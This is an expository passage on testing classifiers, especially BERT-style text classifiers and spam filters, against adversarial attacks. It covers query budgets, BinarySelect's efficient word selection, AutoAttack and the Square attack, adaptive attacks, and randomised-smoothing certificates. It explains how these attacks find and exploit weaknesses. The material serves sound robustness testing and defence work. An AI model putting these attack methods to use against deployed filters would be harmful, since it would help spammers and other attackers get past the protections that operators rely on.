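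Averaging over the attacks makes the defence look even better, at 57% in this example. Wang and Lin summarise their benchmark this way, averaging the relative loss of accuracy under TextFooler and TextBugger. The average would be a suitable measure if an attacker picked an attack at random, but a spammer can try both and send whichever message gets through.

Combining the results of several attacks also combines their invalid examples. If three attacks each reverse the meaning of a different tenth of the texts, up to 30% of the texts could count as errors even though the model was right to change its answer. So the tester has to remove these examples before combining the results.

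### Accuracy against the number of queries

Two models with the same accuracy at the end of a test may have got there very differently. In this invented example, the attacker may make up to 2,000 queries per text:

| Queries made | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 94% |
| 250 | 52% | 88% |
| 500 | 41% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 58% |
| 2,000 | 38% | 38% |

Model 2 lost 20 points of accuracy between 1,000 and 2,000 queries, so an attacker with 4,000 would probably push it below the 38% measured when the tester stopped. Model 1's curve had levelled off, evidently because the search could find no more successful attacks. The remaining texts may still be vulnerable, because the curve also levels off when the search gets no useful signal. The tester should therefore recalibrate an overconfident model before attacking it. An operator who blocks senders after 250 attempts would still do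 much better with Model 2.

For most text attacks, the tester can draw such a curve just by recording the query at which each label flipped. Some attacks need a separate run for each budget because their search schedule depends on it. The Square attack, for example, changes smaller and smaller squares as it runs. By its 1,000th query, a run planned for 10,000 queries has halved the area of the squares four times, while a run planned for 1,000 has halved it eight times. Using only the first 1,000 queries of the longer run would therefore underestimate an attacker who had planned for 1,000.

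### How faster word selection changes the test

The usual greedy search on text ranks the words by deleting each one in turn before it tries any replacement. On a film review of 215 words, an attacker with 200 queries would run out before finishing the ranking. The model's accuracy under attack would equal its clean accuracy, so the test would not measure its robustness.

Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, find influential words with fewer queries. The attacker removes the first half of the text, then the second half instead, and sees which removal lowers the probability of the correct label more. The attacker splits that half again and continues until one word is left. Each split takes two queries, so finding a word in a text of $n$ words takes about

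$$2\log_2 n$$

queries instead of $n$, or about 16 instead of 215. The attacker keeps the scores of the parts already tested, which makes the next word cheaper to find. In a trial on 1,000 IMDB reviews, finding ten words took 57 queries on average, compared with 231 for deleting every word. An attacker with 200 queries would have more than 140 left for trying replacements.

The two methods often choose different words. On average, fewer than four of the ten words BinarySelect chose were among the ten that had the most effect when deleted singly, though random choice matched fewer than two. BinarySelect's attack is therefore weaker. On Yelp reviews, with at most 15 words changed, it reduced the average number of queries against BERT from 222 to 150, but left the model with 52.6% accuracy, compared with 47.2% under the ordinary search. On the much shorter AG News items, it saved no queries.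 When the attacker could change any number of words, BinarySelect used more queries than the ordinary search against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT (526 per IMDB review, compared with 407).

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) combines the two methods. In one version, the attacker first removes whole sentences to find the most influential one, splits it further if it is long, and deletes single words only within the part that remains. Against DistilBERT on IMDB, this reduced the average number of queries by about 15%, from 425 to 362, while the success rate fell only from 99% to 98%. The paper illustrates its headline figure of 25.82% with a fall from 484 queries to 362, but 484 is the average for BinarySelect, which needed more queries than the ordinary search in this test. The averages also leave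 out queries spent on failed attacks.

On average, the ordinary search needs more than 400 queries here, while the newer one needs fewer. With a 400-query budget and the same permitted words, the same model could therefore score lower under the newer search. Papers should report the search method as well as the budget when they publish an accuracy, and a defence tested in 2020 may need retesting even if it hasn't changed. Neither study attacked hardened models, so they don't show how many queries the faster methods would save on those models.

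### AutoAttack and the Square attack

Image researchers have largely standardised their choice of attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into a single test, AutoAttack, which counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth is the Square attack with 5,000 queries, which uses only the model's scores.

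The Square attack first covers the image with vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and as strong as the limit allows, and then tries coloured squares. It never estimates a gradient, so hiding or distorting a model's gradients does not mislead it. It made a regular ResNet-50 misclassify every ImageNet photograph in the test, using an average of 73 queries per photograph.

AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so developers cannot make their own defence look good by tuning an attack badly. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from recent papers on defences. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, by more than ten points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD, it fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

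A defence by Xiao and colleagues shows why one attack is not enough. The model was 79.3% accurate on unaltered images, and its developers had reported 52.4% under attack:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, usual loss | 40.0% |
| PGD, second loss | 32.3% |
| FAB | 79.3% |
| Square | 20.4% |
| All four | 18.5% |

FAB did not fool the model on any image, so a tester who had used it alone would have found no weakness. Square produced most of the successful attacks. For most of the other models, one attack was nearly as strong as all four together, but a tester could not have known in advance which one.

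The second version of PGD is designed for extremely confident models. Its loss divides the gap between the logits of the correct label and its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change this ratio. On one overconfident model, accuracy was 79.7% under PGD with the usual loss and 41.2% under this version. The ratio needs at least three labels, so a tester could not use it on a classifier that only distinguishes positive from negative reviews.

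AutoAttack also made possible RobustBench, a public leaderboard described in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). RobustBench lists more than 120 defended image models with their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also gives the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model, because another attack may reduce accuracy further.

### Why text has no equivalent

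The four attacks in AutoAttack all search the same region, a ball of a stated size around the image. If one attack misses an adversarial example that another finds, its search failed. Text attacks usually differ in both the changes they permit and how they search. When BERT-Attack succeeds where TextFooler fails, the reason may be a better search, a different source of words or a looser similarity limit. Testers also need to check that the altered texts keep their original meaning.

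Most of the ready-made attacks in TextAttack and OpenAttack also date from before 2021, so a tester who runs only those misses Charmer, the newer word-selection methods and rewriting by recent language models.

A text version of AutoAttack would need an agreed set of permitted changes for each family, several different searches over each set, and a common check on labels. TextAttack already lets a tester change the search method while keeping the permitted changes the same, as Yoo and colleagues did for Yelp reviews. Agreeing on the permitted changes is harder, because they depend on what the classifier is for.

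### Attacks designed for the defence

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. A fixed set of attacks cannot take account of how a new defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends adaptive attacks, designed after the defence is finished, using everything known about it and staying within the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the attack has to change too. The paper likens a final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data.

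Developers often run adaptive attacks badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, although the developers had already tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate such attacks. In 2025 and 2026, researchers who re-tested published defences for language models also found that many were much weaker than first reported.

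An adaptive attacker may have only query access. An attacker can lack the classifier's weights but still know that the service corrects spelling before it classifies a message. Charmer's inserted spaces and the attack by Fu and colleagues on distorted scores both exploited a defence's design in this way.

Testers can also use the design of other text defences to choose attacks, such as using words outside the defender's synonym list or texts that an anomaly detector lets through. A developer who knows the defence well can usually think of such attacks but has little incentive to make them succeed, so it helps to have someone else run them.

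### When a query-only attack beats a white-box one

A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and only send queries, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best query-only attack. If a query-only attack does better in a test, the white-box search must have missed inputs that fool the model, and the model's high accuracy under that search overstated its robustness.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found a striking case with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They tested a model that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against changes limited for each pixel, but limited the total change over the whole image instead, measured by the $\ell_2$ norm. PGD had full access and up to 100 random starting points. SignHunter and Square are score-based attacks and had 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the model's accuracy:

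| Largest change | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

With changes of up to 2.5, PGD with 100 starts left the model 36.0% accurate, while Square left it only 2.4% accurate. PGD's own results were also a warning, because accuracy was still falling steeply as the number of starts rose. But comparing PGD with SignHunter would not have revealed a problem, because SignHunter tries only the corners of a box inside the permitted region and missed nearly all of the adversarial examples that Square found.

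Small differences are less alarming. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested another hardened MNIST model on the kind of change it had trained on. The model was 92.58% accurate under Square and 93.33% accurate under the best white-box attack known at the time, so Square lowered the estimate of its robustness by less than a percentage point.

Comparing a gradient-guided attack with a query-only attack on text works only if both may make the same changes. Charmer's success where TextFooler fails doesn't show that TextFooler's search was at fault, because Charmer edits characters while TextFooler replaces words. A tester could run a gradient-guided search and a greedy query search over the same synonyms, with the same limits. If the query search does clearly better, the gradients are misleading, and any defence that looked good only under gradient-based attacks needs another test.

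### What a certificate adds

A failed attack doesn't prove that a text is safe, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on the true accuracy. A certificate gives a lower bound. One of the MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 93.96%, so its true accuracy against all attacks within the same perturbation limits lies between those figures. For text, the two bounds are usually much further apart, as the results for LipsLev showed.

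Randomised smoothing gives the most practical certificates for large text models. CERT-ED and SAFER both use this method, which takes a vote over the model's predictions on random variants of a text. A simplified version of SAFER's argument shows the limits of its guarantee.

Suppose that every word has a list of synonyms, all lists are equally long, and each variant draws each word at random from its list. An attacker replaces $r$ words, and each replacement's list shares a proportion $o$ of its entries with the list of the word it replaces. Then a share of at least $o^r$ of the variants could equally well have come from the original text. The condition for a guarantee is then the same as for CERT-ED, with the overlap of the lists in place of the deletion rate:

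$$\mu_1-\mu_2 > 2\,(1-o^r)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are again the vote shares of the correct label and its closest rival. If the lists share only half of their entries, a single replacement makes the right side 1, and even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. If the attacker types "charmnig", which is on no list, the overlap is zero and the proof no longer applies, though the classifier may still label the text correctly.

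The certificate therefore covers only the changes its designers specified. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites an image attack called Shadow Attack that got past certified defences. It made changes that were larger than the certificates covered but still hard for people to notice, so the proofs remained valid. A text defence certified against synonym swaps needs the same tests against character edits and rewriting as an uncertified one.

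Within the certificate's limits, though, a model's certified accuracy will not change as attacks improve, whereas faster word selection or a larger query budget may lower its accuracy under attack.

### The case against demanding every attack

Thorough testing can take a lot of computation. With 1,000 texts, five attacks and a limit of 2,200 queries per text for each attack, a tester may need 11 million queries for one model. If the defence classifies 100 variants of each queried text, that becomes 1.1 billion runs of the classifier.

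Ordinary models take less computing time to test. Belde and colleagues needed about half an hour on a data-centre graphics processor to run one attack against one model on 1,000 texts. At that rate, testing eleven defences on two datasets, with five attacks and three training runs each, would take about a week on one processor. Hardened models would take longer, because searches that fail use more queries. Computing time is therefore a good reason to test smoothed defences on fewer texts, but not to test an ordinary hardened BERT against TextFooler alone.

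A tester who needs only the combined accuracy can save queries by giving each attack just the texts that survived the previous ones. In the example with ten texts, attack A would run on all ten, B on the remaining five and C on the last two. That makes 17 searches instead of 30, with the same combined accuracy of 10%. But the tester no longer learns how B and C would have done alone, which a developer needs to know to improve the defence.

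Some attacks also do not belong in the threat model. A classifier that reads transcripts of phone calls never receives look-alike letters, and a filter for text messages does not need to handle reordered text, because phones do not transmit it intact. Including such attacks in the test would lower the combined accuracy without reflecting any risk to the operator, and a developer might give up accuracy on ordinary messages to defend against them.

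The combined accuracies of two defences are comparable only if both were tested against the same attacks. Combined accuracy can only fall or stay the same as attacks are added, so a developer who tests against ten attacks will tend to report a lower figure than one who tests against three.

A tester can reasonably leave out a family of attacks because real attackers couldn't use it, but not because the defence can't handle it. Spammers, for example, can change a word's first and last letters, so a spam filter test shouldn't exclude those changes. If the tester names the excluded families and explains the exclusions before running the test, an operator who faces different attackers can see which results are missing.
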